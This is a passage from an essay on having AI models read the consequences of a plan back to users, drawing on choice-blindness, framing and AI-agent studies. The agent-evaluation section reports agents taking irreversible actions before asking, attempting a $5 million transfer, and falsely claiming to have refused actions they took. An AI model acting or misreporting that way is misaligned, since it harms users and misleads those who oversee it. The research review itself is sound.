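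This would give the assistant much more information than a "yes". Suppose the user with $10,000 replies, "So the worst case is that I lose $1,400." The number is right, but the user has mistaken it for the maximum loss, and the assistant can correct them. A user who writes "the files go in the bin and I can get them back" has overlooked the January deadline. Both users might have said yes to the original readback, leaving the assistant unaware of the misunderstanding.

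Speakers are also poor judges of how well they explain things. Talevski and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of surgeons thought they communicated well with their patients, but only 21% of the patients reported satisfactory communication. In another study, 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could correctly state it. A developer could easily make the same mistake by assuming that a readback is clear, and users' restatements would show which wording they misunderstand.

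However, a user can understand a consequence and still not want it. Someone who had a $500 loss in mind could accurately restate the risk as "I could be down $1,400 and there's no limit." Restating the loss may prompt them to object, but none of these trials tested that. The assistant would still have to also ask whether they accept the risk.

A restatement is also easier to fake in writing. A patient in a surgeon's office has to remember what the surgeon said, while a user can retype or paste the readback from the screen. AHRQ's warning about patients who parrot the clinician applies even more strongly here. Users who want to save effort, like the speakers in Davies's recordings, will probably copy the readback.

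Whether restating is worth the user's time depends on what is at stake. If it took 2.6 minutes, as in the VA trial, and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, it would cost them $1.30. With the illustrative numbers from the cost rule and $2,000 at stake, restating would be worth it if it raised the share of misreadings that users catch by one percentage point. For a $20 purchase, it wouldn't be worth it even if users caught every misreading.

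It is harder to estimate how much a read-back would try a user's patience. The VA patients didn't mind repeating the risks, but they were about to have an operation and did it once, with a doctor in front of them. Someone who has asked an assistant to tidy a drive expects to save time, and might abandon the task or switch to an assistant that doesn't ask. Even clinicians use teach-back inconsistently, though they have professional reasons to use it, and Talevski and colleagues list lack of time among the likely causes.

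It would make sense to ask users to restate a plan only for rare decisions that are large or irreversible, and to ask them to restate as little as possible. Before deleting files, for example, the assistant could show the user a list with each file's backup status, leave the number of unrecoverable files out of its summary, and ask, "Which of these would you be unable to get back after January 4?" If the user names the photos and the thesis drafts, they have looked at the list, but the assistant would still need to ask whether they are willing to lose the photos. If the user answers "none", they have misunderstood the plan, and the assistant should explain it again before it deletes anything.

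## Whether people notice a wrong account of their own choices

Asking users to restate a plan is too much trouble for most decisions, so an assistant usually has to rely on them to notice when a readback is wrong. Psychologists have tested a similar ability by showing people a choice they didn't make as if it were their own. Many people accept it and give reasons for it, an effect called choice blindness.

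Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, used a card trick to swap people's choices. They showed 40 people, mostly students, 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of these cases, the experimenter secretly handed over the other face. Participants objected at once to 11% of the swaps. They noticed another 9% when they later saw the face they had chosen, and said at the end that something had seemed strange in a further 13%. They never mentioned the remaining two-thirds.

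The effect also occurs with food and drink. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) ran a tasting stall in a supermarket, where shoppers chose between two jams or two teas. They secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers tasted their choice again and explained it.

The choice of jam matters little, though. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) tried the same trick with pension choices, which are much closer to the decision of the user with $10,000 to invest.

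### A pension portfolio with one fund swapped

McLaughlin and Somerville analysed the choices of 98 people, who read brochures from fictional pension companies. Each brochure described 10 to 12 funds, arranged from low to high risk. Participants picked three to six funds and decided what percentage of an imaginary pension to put in each, which took them 4.7 minutes on average.

The experimenters then took away the brochure and the answer sheet. About five seconds later they displayed the portfolio on a screen and asked the participant to explain each fund. Participants did this up to five times, with a different company each time. In the second portfolio, the experimenters replaced one fund with another of similar risk. In the fourth, they replaced one fund with a clearly more or less risky one.

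Of the 98 participants, 24 (24.5%) noticed the swap to a similar fund. The experiment ended for anyone who noticed a swap, so only the other 74 saw the swap to a fund of clearly different risk, and 25 of them (33.8%) noticed it. The 24 who had already finished would probably have noticed this easier swap too, and counting them as if they had raises the figure to 49 of 98 (50%). Across both kinds of swap, the detection rate was 28.5% without that assumption and 37.2% with it. The 35% used earlier in the cost rule falls within this range.

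People who missed a swap often seemed not to have read the screen closely. In 62% of the 115 unnoticed swaps that the researchers analysed, the participant's explanation fitted the fund they had originally chosen. One person had picked a low-risk fund called "Assurance" and described its replacement, "Accelerated Equity", as "a sure-fire thing". In another 20%, the explanation contradicted the original choice. Someone who had chosen US and European bonds praised an Asian fund because the region was booming. In the other 18%, participants gave a vague explanation or none.

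An assistant could use this by asking why the user likes a plan. If they approve a share fund "because it's safe", the assistant knows something is wrong, which a simple yes wouldn't reveal. Asking wouldn't expose all of the 62%, because the raters also included in that group explanations that could have fitted either fund.

The detection rate was about 4 percentage points higher for each extra minute participants spent building the portfolios, 8 points higher for each additional correct answer in a short finance quiz, and 6 points lower for each extra fund in the portfolio. These are correlations, since participants chose how long to take and how many funds to pick. People who already had a pension were 25 points less likely to notice, possibly because the task interested them less.

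A cautious attitude to risk made no measurable difference. Neither did a sentence in half the participants' briefings warning that employers might cheat staff by changing their pension choices. A general reminder to check carefully may therefore achieve little.

The result for time is discouraging for an assistant's readback because it concerns how long people spent on the original choice. The pension participants had studied a brochure and picked named funds. A user who typed "I'm OK with some risk" may have thought about it for two seconds and has no list of funds to compare with the readback.

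### Noticing without saying so

Users should find it easier to point out a mistake in a consequence readback than the pension participants did in their portfolios, because the assistant asks users directly whether it has understood them. The experimenter asked the participants to explain the portfolio on the screen without asking whether it was the one they had chosen, so anyone who spotted a strange fund had to interrupt the task to point out the mistake.

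Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that many people notice when their choice has been swapped but keep quiet. They had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer, which showed the wrong photograph as the participant's choice in eight of 30 trials. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Counting the swaps identified only then, participants had noticed 92%. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between faces. They objected to 60% of the swaps at the time, and the total rose to 72% with those they identified later.

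Over the two experiments, participants later identified about 65% of the swaps they hadn't reported at the time. They probably guessed some of these, at least for the faces, where about a third of the pairs they picked out hadn't been swapped. But their pupils also widened during swaps they didn't report, which suggests surprise.

Grassi and colleagues asked people why they had not reported swaps. Of 13 who had reported only some, 11 thought they might have pressed the wrong key. Nine of the ten who reported none assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

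| What people chose between | Reported by | Swaps noticed at the time | Including swaps noticed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, on cards | Johansson and colleagues | 11% | 33% |
| Pension funds | McLaughlin and Somerville | 25% | 28.5% |
| Photographs, on a computer | Grassi and colleagues | 56% | 92% |
| Faces, on a computer | Grassi and colleagues | 60% | 72% |

The later figures aren't strictly comparable. Grassi and colleagues told people about the swaps before asking them to identify any, while McLaughlin and Somerville asked their participants only whether anything had seemed suspicious. Those participants might have recognised more swaps in a proper memory test.

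Users could easily react like the people who blamed the keyboard. Someone who sees "$1,400" and doesn't remember agreeing to it may assume they ticked a box months ago. An assistant could make it easier to object by saying where the figure came from: "You didn't give me a number, so $1,400 is my guess."

Trust also seems to affect whether people report a mismatch. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants were given hints about the experimenter's competence. They reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. This is another reason to expect fewer corrections when an assistant is usually right. The assistant can say which parts of a readback it is unsure of, but it shouldn't pretend to be incompetent.

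People are also better at noticing swaps of things they care about. Somerville and McGowan (2016), in *Can chocolate cure blindness?*, tested children aged 8 to 12. Many missed swapped faces, but only 10–20% missed swapped chocolate, and children who said they liked chocolate more were more likely to notice. Whether they actually received the chocolate they had chosen made no difference.

That last result is a reason to doubt that users will check carefully just because their own money is at stake, although a chocolate matters much less than a pension. Familiarity with the details may help more. The user with the crowded drive would probably spot "Thesis drafts" in a list of files to delete, but could miss a wrong figure for a fund they had never heard of.

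### When a wrong account changes the preference

A wrong readback might change what a user wants. This would be more serious than the user only missing the error, because a user who still knows what they want may object later. In the card experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose again from all the pairs, this time without any tricks. Participants picked the same face in 93% of the pairs where they had received the right photograph, but in only 57% of the pairs where they had received the wrong one.

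*How false feedback influences decision-makers' risk preferences* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this also happens with risk. The researchers recruited 240 people from a British online panel and divided them into four groups of 60. Two groups made 63 choices between a certain gain and a gamble, such as £5.20 for sure or a 1% chance of winning £400. The other two made equivalent choices about losses.

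Participants then saw all 63 choices again, with one option in each highlighted as their earlier choice. The researchers asked them to confirm their choices by choosing again. In each case, the highlighting was correct for one of the two groups and marked the opposite of every earlier choice for the other. Finally, everyone went through the choices a third time with nothing highlighted.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a consequence readback because the researchers asked people to confirm. They measured the share of each person's preferences that were risk averse, meaning that the person preferred a guaranteed amount to a gamble worth the same on average.

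| | First choices | Confirming, with the wrong option highlighted | Final choices | Final choices after correct highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 85% | 68% | 73% | 87% |
| Losses | 24% | 51% | 40% | 24% |

People who saw a false record of their choices became less cautious about gains and more cautious about losses, in both cases moving towards the choices they hadn't made. Some of this change persisted after the highlighting was gone.

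Kusev and colleagues write in a short summary of the work that participants confirmed the option they hadn't preferred, but the figures in the paper suggest that they did so only some of the time. The paper doesn't give the share of false choices that people confirmed. If they had confirmed all of them, the 85% would have fallen to roughly 15% and the 24% would have risen to roughly 76%. The actual shifts were about a quarter of that size for gains and half for losses.

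Both shifts also went towards 50%, where careless clicking would have taken them. Someone who saw all 63 of their choices reversed might have concluded that the survey was broken and stopped trying. They also had little reason to try hard, since they received £1 whatever they chose. The card experiment is less open to this objection, because the same people repeated 93% of their other choices in the same round.

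If the effect is real, a wrong readback could alter the preference it was meant to check. Suppose the user with $10,000 has a $500 loss in mind, reads that they might be down more than $1,400, and says yes. The next time the assistant asks, they may sincerely answer that $1,400 is about right. The developer's log would show an approval and no correction, and the assistant would be more confident in the wrong figure.

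If the user now accepts the larger loss, whether the readback is still a misreading depends partly on whether the new preference lasts until the loss arrives. In Kusev and colleagues' experiment, which took about 17 minutes, the shift had already shrunk by the final round. A fund might take years to fall, and by then the user may feel as they did before they saw the readback. Even if the change lasted, the assistant would have accidentally created the attitude to risk that it was supposed to follow.

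### An experiment that found no change

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a test with real money and found no evidence for a related effect that psychologists have argued for, that choosing something makes people like it more even if the choice was arbitrary. If the effect does exist, each readback a user approves could make them a little fonder of the kind of risk it describes.

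The design gave people an obvious reason to choose or reject a particular target lottery. One target paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants compared it with a plainly worse lottery, for example one with the same prizes but a lower chance of the larger one, and so chose the target. Others compared it with a plainly better lottery and rejected it. Each person made eight choices like this.

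Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery that involved a real trade-off, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise. The researchers paid each participant according to one of their choices, picked at random.

The main analysis covered the 586 people who had made the obvious choice every time. Those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them again an average of 6.05 times out of eight. Those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times, and a separate group who had never seen them before picked them 6.06 times. Almost everyone picked the target in four of the eight pairs, so those pairs left little room for an effect. But in the four harder pairs, the two main groups never differed by more than about three percentage points.

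This only partly conflicts with the result from Kusev and colleagues. Alós-Ferrer and Granic didn't tell participants anything false. A person who takes a 32% chance of a prize over a 27% chance of the same prize learns nothing about their attitude to risk, because anyone would do the same. A person who reads that they turned down £5.20 for a 1% chance of £400 might conclude that they enjoy gambling. Both results could be correct if people change their preferences only when an apparent choice seems to reveal something about them.

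The two experiments conflict on how easily preferences between simple gambles change. Alós-Ferrer and Granic's result gives reason to expect smaller shifts when people have money at stake and are attentive. They also criticise earlier studies for using hypothetical choices and deception, and Kusev and colleagues used both. Repeating the false-record experiment with real payments would show how much of the shift remains.

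An assistant's wrong readback looks more like the false record, because it gives the user an account of their own attitude to risk. Approving a long series of plainly sensible plans looks more like the lottery experiment, so it is less likely to change a user's risk tolerance by itself.

### Dollar amounts and the order of the answers

If the user has no settled preference yet, the way the assistant asks can influence the answer even if it never says anything false.

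Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, surveyed more than 3,000 members of an American investors' association. One question asked how far a $100,000 investment could fall in a year before they could no longer tolerate it. The four answers ran from "−10% (−$10,000)" to "−40% (−$40,000)". The share of people who chose the largest loss was 28% when it came last in the list and 39% when it came first.

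About 92% of the participants had invested for more than 20 years, and the question stated the loss in dollars as well as percentages. Concrete amounts don't remove the bias. They may reduce it, but the researchers didn't test a version of the question without dollar amounts.

Overall, the order had almost no effect on factual questions, such as those about age and education. It mattered for opinions and forecasts, where people are less sure of the answer. Yan and colleagues suggest that people treat the first figure they see as an anchor and don't move far enough away from it.

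They then ran a trial with 7,141 clients of a Chinese robo-adviser, a company that recommends investments automatically. The clients answered an 11-question survey that listed the most cautious answers first for about half of them and the boldest first for the rest. Listing the boldest first raised the average risk score by 3.35 points, on a scale from 18 to 89. It put 57% of clients in the highest of five risk categories, compared with 48% for the other order. The number in the lowest category fell from 161 to 78.

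The order of the answers also affected how people invested. Among the 1,746 clients who bought the company's automated portfolios during the trial, those who saw the boldest answers first put about 3,280 yuan more into the "Aggressive" strategy, or about 12% of the average purchase. But across the whole trial, clients who saw that order were 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy an automated portfolio.

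Yan and colleagues suspect that some clients backed out because they found the strategy matching their inflated category too risky. If so, they corrected the error only when they saw an actual product, and some may have missed a suitable investment. Describing the consequences earlier could have let them ask for a safer plan, though the trial didn't test this.

A readback usually contains one figure instead of a list, so the 11-point gap doesn't measure how far "$1,400" would shift a user's answer. The effect could be stronger, because the assistant presents the figure as its understanding of the user and offers no alternatives. It could be weaker for someone who already has a firm limit.

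Describing an outcome as a loss may also influence the user. In Kusev and colleagues' experiment, people given correct feedback were cautious in 87% of their final preferences about gains but only 24% of those about losses, where they mostly preferred a gamble to a certain loss.

Suppose the user's fund has fallen from $10,000 to $9,000. Asking whether they want to accept a $1,000 loss or hold on for a chance to recover it encourages them to gamble. If the assistant instead asks whether they want to keep $9,000 or risk ending up with $8,000, the same person might sell. This is an extrapolation, because Kusev and colleagues compared actual gains with actual losses, not two descriptions of the same outcome. But the assistant can reduce the risk of swaying the user by giving both the change and the balance, as in "You'd be down $1,000, with $9,000 left."

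### Designs that rely less on noticing

These experiments suggest several ways to design a readback. Researchers have tested some of the underlying effects, but none of these studies tested the designs with an AI assistant.

The assistant should ask for the user's limit before showing its own. If the user says "$500", the assistant can compare that with its plan and point out any difference. The user then doesn't have to notice the mismatch, and the assistant's figure can't anchor their answer.

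The assistant should then keep the user's answer on the screen beside the readback. The pension participants had to rely on memory because the experimenters had taken away their answer sheets. A line such as "You said $500; this plan has a 5 in 100 chance of losing more than $1,400" would make a swap like the one in that experiment much easier to notice.

Some users can't name a figure, but if the assistant offers them a list, the order of the options can again affect their answer. Yan and colleagues propose asking two different questions about risk tolerance, one with the boldest answer first and the other with it last, and averaging the results. They haven't tested this. If the two answers were very different, the assistant would learn that the user has no firm limit, which an average would hide. It could then choose the more cautious plan or explain the choice further.

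The assistant could offer two contrasting interpretations by asking, "Would you rather have a plan that rarely loses more than $500, or one that rarely loses more than $1,400 but should grow faster?" The user can't answer with an automatic yes, and neither figure is presented as a choice they already made.

The order of the two options could still bias the answer, and randomizing it would only balance the bias across many users, without helping any particular one. The two amounts also suggest a range, so someone who had $100 in mind might settle for $500 because it is the smaller. The assistant should therefore let users answer "neither". This design takes more effort from the user than a single statement, and it makes most sense when the assistant is unsure which of two plans to follow.

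Participants with more funds in their portfolios were less likely to notice a swap. If the number of funds caused this, cutting a portfolio from six funds to three would raise the detection rate by about 18 percentage points. The true gain could be smaller, because people who pick six funds may differ in other ways from people who pick three. When revising a plan, the assistant could change one item at a time and show only the new item and its effect: "I'd replace the bond fund with a share fund. The 1-in-20 loss rises from $500 to $1,400."

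Small changes are also risky, because people noticed the wrong fund less often when it was similar to the one they had chosen than when it was clearly different. An assistant that raised the possible loss from $500 to $700, then to $900, could eventually reach $1,400 without any single step looking wrong. Each update should therefore also repeat the user's original limit.

A developer could test all three designs by asking people for their limits, waiting a while, and then showing some of them a readback with the wrong figure. Asking again a week later would show whether the people who approved the wrong figure had come to prefer it. The test would also need correct readbacks, because a design that makes users suspicious of every figure would raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

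## What tests of AI systems show

A consequence readback works only if the assistant recognises that it should check before acting, predicts what its plan could do, and lets that prediction guide its choice. The user also has to notice if the readback is wrong. Researchers have tested all of these abilities with AI systems, but mostly in separate experiments.

### Recognising when to ask

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 AI models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces, with tools for actions such as sending email, deleting files and transferring money. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task has one change, such as a missing detail or contradictory records, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes the pair only if it acts in the first task and holds back in the second. An agent that always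 acted or always refused would score zero, and one that guessed at random would pass at most 25% of pairs.

On average, models passed 45.7% of the tasks, and the best two passed just under 60%. Of the eight task categories, ambiguous instructions and high-stakes actions are closest to the cases where reading consequences back to the user would help.

| Model | All pairs | Ambiguous instructions | High-stakes actions |
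|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 53.3% | 44.8% |

Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a gap of a few points between models means little. Still, none of the 17 models passed more than 53.3% of the pairs in either category.

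Most of the failures came from acting too readily. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks where it should hold back than on those where it should act.

Under the cost rule, an assistant should check more often when a mistake would do more harm. The models didn't seem to do this. Of the tasks where they should have held back, they did so in 58.5% of those that would change something, such as sending an email, and in 61.8% of those that only asked for a report. A developer could therefore use ordinary software to require a readback before any permanent deletion or any purchase above a set amount, regardless of the model's judgment.

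The timing of the question also matters. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed to have refused. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

Developers have released stronger models since this test, so the scores are probably out of date. The test also gives an agent credit for any clarifying question, even a bare "Are you sure?", so it doesn't measure whether the question would expose a misreading. It counts stopping to ask as holding back, so an agent that read back its plan before every irreversible action would fail many of the tasks where it should act, even though some of that caution might be worthwhile.

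If an assistant asks in 59% of the cases where it should, and users catch 35% of misreadings when it asks, users catch only about 21% of misreadings overall. Zhou and colleagues' scheduled checkpoints avoid the losses from failing to ask, because the agent doesn't have to notice that it should stop.

### Knowing about a risk and taking it anyway

An assistant may recognise a danger when asked about it but overlook it during a task. To measure this, Tang, Li and colleagues collected 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky (*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, 2025). In one, the user wanted to free up space on a nearly full disk, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important.

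Each run was the basis for three tests. In the first, a model read a short description of the situation and the action and judged whether the action was risky. In the second, it judged the full record of the run. In the third, it took over the task just before the risky step and chose what to do next.

Models recognised the risk in more than 98% of the short descriptions, but in 60% to 88% of the full records. When they had to act, they chose a completely safe next step in 5% to 26% of cases. The gap between spotting a risk and avoiding it wasn't clearly smaller in the more capable models of the time.

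The gap partly results from how the researchers built the tests. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The cases also came from runs in which agents had already made a mistake, which makes them harder than ordinary work. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well behind the best. The 5% to 26% range therefore doesn't show how often a current assistant acts safely.

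Tang and colleagues tried a remedy that is probably more useful to a developer than the scores. A second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action and sent risky ones back for revision. Before the review, another step rewrote the run as a short general description, because models were best at judging those.

| Model | Safe next steps, no help | With safety instructions | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
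| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 55% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 69% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 17% | 45% |

The scores measure only safety, so a reviewer that blocked every action would also score well. But the result suggests that an assistant should draft its readback as a separate step, by asking what its plan could do to the user, rather than rely on noticing the danger while it works.

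Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked inside three mid-sized open models to find out why a model's judgement of an action can differ from its choice of what to do. They gave each model the same scenario in two forms. In one it labelled a proposed action "allow" or "block", and in the other it chose between possible actions. Sometimes a model labelled an action "block" but still preferred it when choosing.

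The researchers could still read signs of the danger from a model's internal state while it was choosing an action. But when they altered that state to push the verdict towards "block", the model's preference between actions moved only 1% to 4% as far as when they targeted the choice of action directly.

What a model has written down may have more influence. In one of the three, an alteration that flipped the written verdict also strongly changed the later action, while alterations that left the verdict the same had almost no effect. This evidence is thin, but it is a reason to have an assistant write out the user's limit before it chooses a fund. The assistant would still need a separate check that the order matches the limit.

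A model's financial choices can also be inconsistent with its own probability estimates. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, asked models to choose between a safe asset and a risky one after showing them images unrelated to the returns. Cheerful images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but had little effect on the probabilities the models gave. An assistant influenced in this way could pick a fund for a bad reason and still tell the user the right odds. Hearing the odds before the assistant bought the fund would let the user reject it if they were unacceptable.

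### Predicting what an action will do

A readback also needs an accurate forecast. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a forecasting model that predicted whether each proposed action would break the task's safety rules, immediately or several steps later.

Seven forecasting models were often accurate overall but missed many of the risky actions. High overall accuracy is easy to reach when most actions are safe. If five actions in 100 are risky, a forecaster that always predicts "safe" is 95% accurate but misses all five. Several models also missed far more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action.

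Deleting files has this kind of delayed consequence, because the files are lost only when the system empties the bin. An assistant that forecasts only the next step could truthfully report that nothing is lost. The fund is different because its forecast comes from a calculation, so the model doesn't have to imagine a chain of events. Zhao and colleagues tested forecasts of broken rules, so their results don't show how well a model estimates the size of a loss.

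They then tested whether forecasts made agents safer. Some agents could consult the forecaster when they wanted to. For others, the software checked every eligible action and blocked any that the forecaster considered unsafe. These are the safety scores on office-style computer tasks, out of 100:

| Agent | No forecasts | Optional forecasts | Forecasts that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
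| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Optional forecasts made little difference, and two of the four agents did slightly worse with them. Blocking raised all four scores, but it used about six times as much computation, and three of the agents completed less of their work. In simulated household tasks, blocking clearly increased only one agent's share of tasks done both successfully and safely.

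Even the improvement from blocking depended little on the forecasts' content. When the researchers replaced that content with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the forecasts, task completion fell to 13.7 and safety reached 90.1, since an agent that does very little breaks few rules.

An assistant could try the action on a copy first and report what happened. For the crowded drive, it could run its deletion on a copy of the file list and count what remained. For Qwen, trying each action in a separate sandbox gave a safety score of 84.7, no better than ordinary forecasts, because the agent still broke rules later in the task. The trial run would make the readback more accurate, but the assistant would have to check again if it changed its plan.

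### Users who can't tell good advice from bad

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes close to the case where an assistant asks at the right time but has misread the user. The researchers recruited 64 people interested in investing and kept valid data from 60. Each participant read a short story about an imaginary investor and answered an AI adviser's questions as that investor. The researchers had written three preferences into each story, so they could count how many the adviser picked up.

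| Investor | AI advisers | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, likes healthcare companies | 78% | 78% |
| Wants steady income | 82% | 89% |
| Accepts risk, looks for undervalued companies | 53% | 89% |

Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the AI advisers learned almost nothing about the risk-taker. The expert interviewed only three people for each investor, so those figures are rough. Some errors occurred because participants confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock". In other cases, the model recorded preferences that participants hadn't expressed, especially when their answers conflicted. For example, someone wanted stocks in companies that sell non-essential goods, which tend to rise and fall with the economy, but also wanted stocks that don't.

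After the interview, software wrote a summary of the investor's preferences and passed it to the adviser. The procedure gave participants no chance to read or correct the summary, although they had read the story and might have caught some of the errors.

The errors mattered later, when participants discussed four stocks with the adviser and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship and −1 is the reverse order. Participants averaged 0.48 when the adviser had a mostly correct summary, 0.11 when it had no summary, and −0.23 when it had a mostly wrong one.

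Participants didn't seem to notice the difference between the personalised adviser and the one with no summary. They rated how well each understood their needs on a seven-point scale, giving the personalised adviser 5.72 and the other 5.76. In a second comparison, participants were more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one, even though their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to the extroverted one (0.12 against 0.26).

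The adviser ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even then, so a current assistant would probably make fewer mistakes. The participants judged the advice poorly, and that is less likely to have changed. But they were acting for an imaginary investor, and rating an adviser is harder than spotting a false statement about oneself. Someone who rates a bad adviser 5.7 out of 7 might still object when wrongly told, "You want steady dividends and no surprises."

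People are also poor judges of how well an AI represents their attitude to risk. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. On 13 new pairs, an AI with only the written instructions made the same choice as its user 71% of the time. An AI that saw the user's earlier choices did so 74% of the time, and seeing two of those choices was enough to do as well as an AI with the instructions.

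Participants then had to pick one of these AIs to act for them, with real money at stake, and did no better than chance at picking the one that matched their own choices more often. They had written their instructions with those choices in front of them, which takes far more effort than typing "I'm OK with some risk", and the AI still chose differently from them 29% of the time. Some of this mismatch probably comes from people's own inconsistency, which no assistant could predict. Still, the result supports asking a user to choose between two concrete plans before asking them to describe their risk tolerance.

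### Judging an interpretation by its results

Programmers who give an AI a vague request for code also need to check whether it understood them. They can read the code or look at what it does in a particular case. Experiments that compare these two methods come closest to testing whether concrete consequences help people notice a misunderstanding.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested this with 15 programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). One task asked for a function that recognises two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Some of the AI's versions also accepted three groups. Few people would notice this in the code, but it becomes obvious if the assistant asks whether "aa_bb_cc" should count.

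Each programmer did three tasks, each with a different assistant, and in each task had to find the one correct version of the code among five. The first assistant just showed the code. The second began with two example cases and their results, and asked whether each result was right. The third gave the same cases without results and asked the programmer to supply the results. The second and third then removed any version that contradicted the programmer's answers.

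| What the assistant did first | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Showed a result to accept or reject | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Asked for the result | 64% | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise to 64% could be. The differences in time weren't statistically significant either, but checking the examples didn't seem to slow people down, and they found the work less demanding.

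The examples clarified the request, but they also removed one or two wrong versions, which made the final choice easier. The experiment can't separate these effects, so the 84% isn't a detection rate. An assistant that drops an interpretation after the user rejects its consequences would get both benefits.

In the underscore task, both results that the assistant showed were wrong, and every programmer who saw them rejected them. There were only about five of these programmers, but they did much better than the pension investors who missed a swapped fund. The programmers had the written request in front of them, and the assistant had asked directly whether the result was right.

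Another task complicates the advice to ask for the user's limit first. Everyone accepted the correct result for a list of numbers when the assistant showed it, but half gave the wrong result when the assistant asked them for it. Seeing the answer may have helped people think, or it may have let them avoid thinking. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have accepted a wrong answer. An assistant could ask for a limit first and then show an example of what that limit would allow, which gives the user a chance to catch a mistake.

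*Intent Formalization* (2026) recommends choosing examples for which the possible interpretations produce different results. Fakhoury and colleagues score each example by counting how many versions pass and how many fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. Suppose an assistant has six interpretations of "clean this up". All six would delete an old screenshot, so asking about it scores 0. Two would delete a 2019 tax return and four would keep it, which scores 2/4, or 0.5. Three would delete a colleague's draft, which scores 1, because either answer from the user would rule out half of the interpretations.

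This score doesn't measure the harm from a mistake. If only one interpretation would delete the photos from 2016, the photos score 1/5, but the user would care about them far more than about the draft. An assistant should weigh how well an example separates the interpretations against what the user could lose.

People who can't read code can also judge its results. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, recruited 11 students with no experience of database queries. For each of 240 requests, software built a tiny database and ran several possible queries on it, and students chose the result they thought was right. One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A wrong query would return "Alice" if one Alice had a cat and a different Alice had a dog, a mistake that is easy to see in a database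 with just those two students.

The students chose the right result 72% of the time. Their combined answers picked the right query for 75% of requests, compared with 59% for the AI's first guess and 75% for the database experts who originally labelled the requests. The study shows that people can correct an interpretation they couldn't have read, much as a user who has never heard of standard deviation can object to losing $1,400. It doesn't show that results work better than descriptions, because no group judged a written description of the queries.

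The size of the databases probably mattered too. The ones the students saw averaged about eight records, while the usual sample databases had thousands. This supports naming a few well-chosen files in a readback instead of listing all 300.

Other experiments give a more mixed picture:

- *SQLucid* (2024) combined intermediate query results with step-by-step explanations that users could edit. People completed database tasks more accurately than with existing tools, but the results and explanations came together, so either could be responsible.
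- *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) let some programmers watch the values their code produced as it ran. All six failures to check the AI's code properly were in the group without this display, though the difference could be due to chance.
- *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) cites a controlled study in which interactive tools for repairing AI-written queries gave no significant gain in accuracy or speed over editing the query directly.

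In most of these experiments, somebody else had also decided the right answer to the request, so participants judged what a sentence meant rather than what they themselves wanted. A few of the students in Zhong and colleagues' experiment wasted time on vague requests, such as one about "Kyle" when the database contained two Kyles. A user who hasn't settled on a risk limit has the same difficulty.

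### The closest test with risk tolerance

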